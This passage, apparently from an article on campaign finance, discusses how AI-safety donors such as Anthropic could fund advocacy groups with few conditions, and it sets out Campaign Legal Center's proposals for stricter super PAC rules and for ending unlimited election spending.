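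Donors can help by promising several years of support with few conditions, so that a group doesn't have to please them every year. They would have to keep paying even when the group criticised their employer. Anthropic could not drop every condition, because the law bars government contractors from paying for federal election campaigns, but it could promise not to reduce its support over a policy disagreement.

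Leicht's proposal to fund many separate groups would do little for political equality, because the same few hundred people could be paying for all of them.

Campaign Legal Center wants to change the law for everyone, with stronger disclosure rules, stricter limits on cooperation between super PACs and candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending. The limits on cooperation would affect safety groups too. Transformer reports that a government accountability group had concerns about the close ties between Bores's campaign and Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported him. Stricter limits would make such super PACs less useful to candidates, because the two could share less information.

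Ending unlimited spending would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the country to amend the Constitution, so it will not happen soon. Reform would end both the safety donors' super PACs and Leading the Future. Donors who say they spend only because the industry does should be willing to accept that trade, and could show it by giving some of their money to the campaign for reform.
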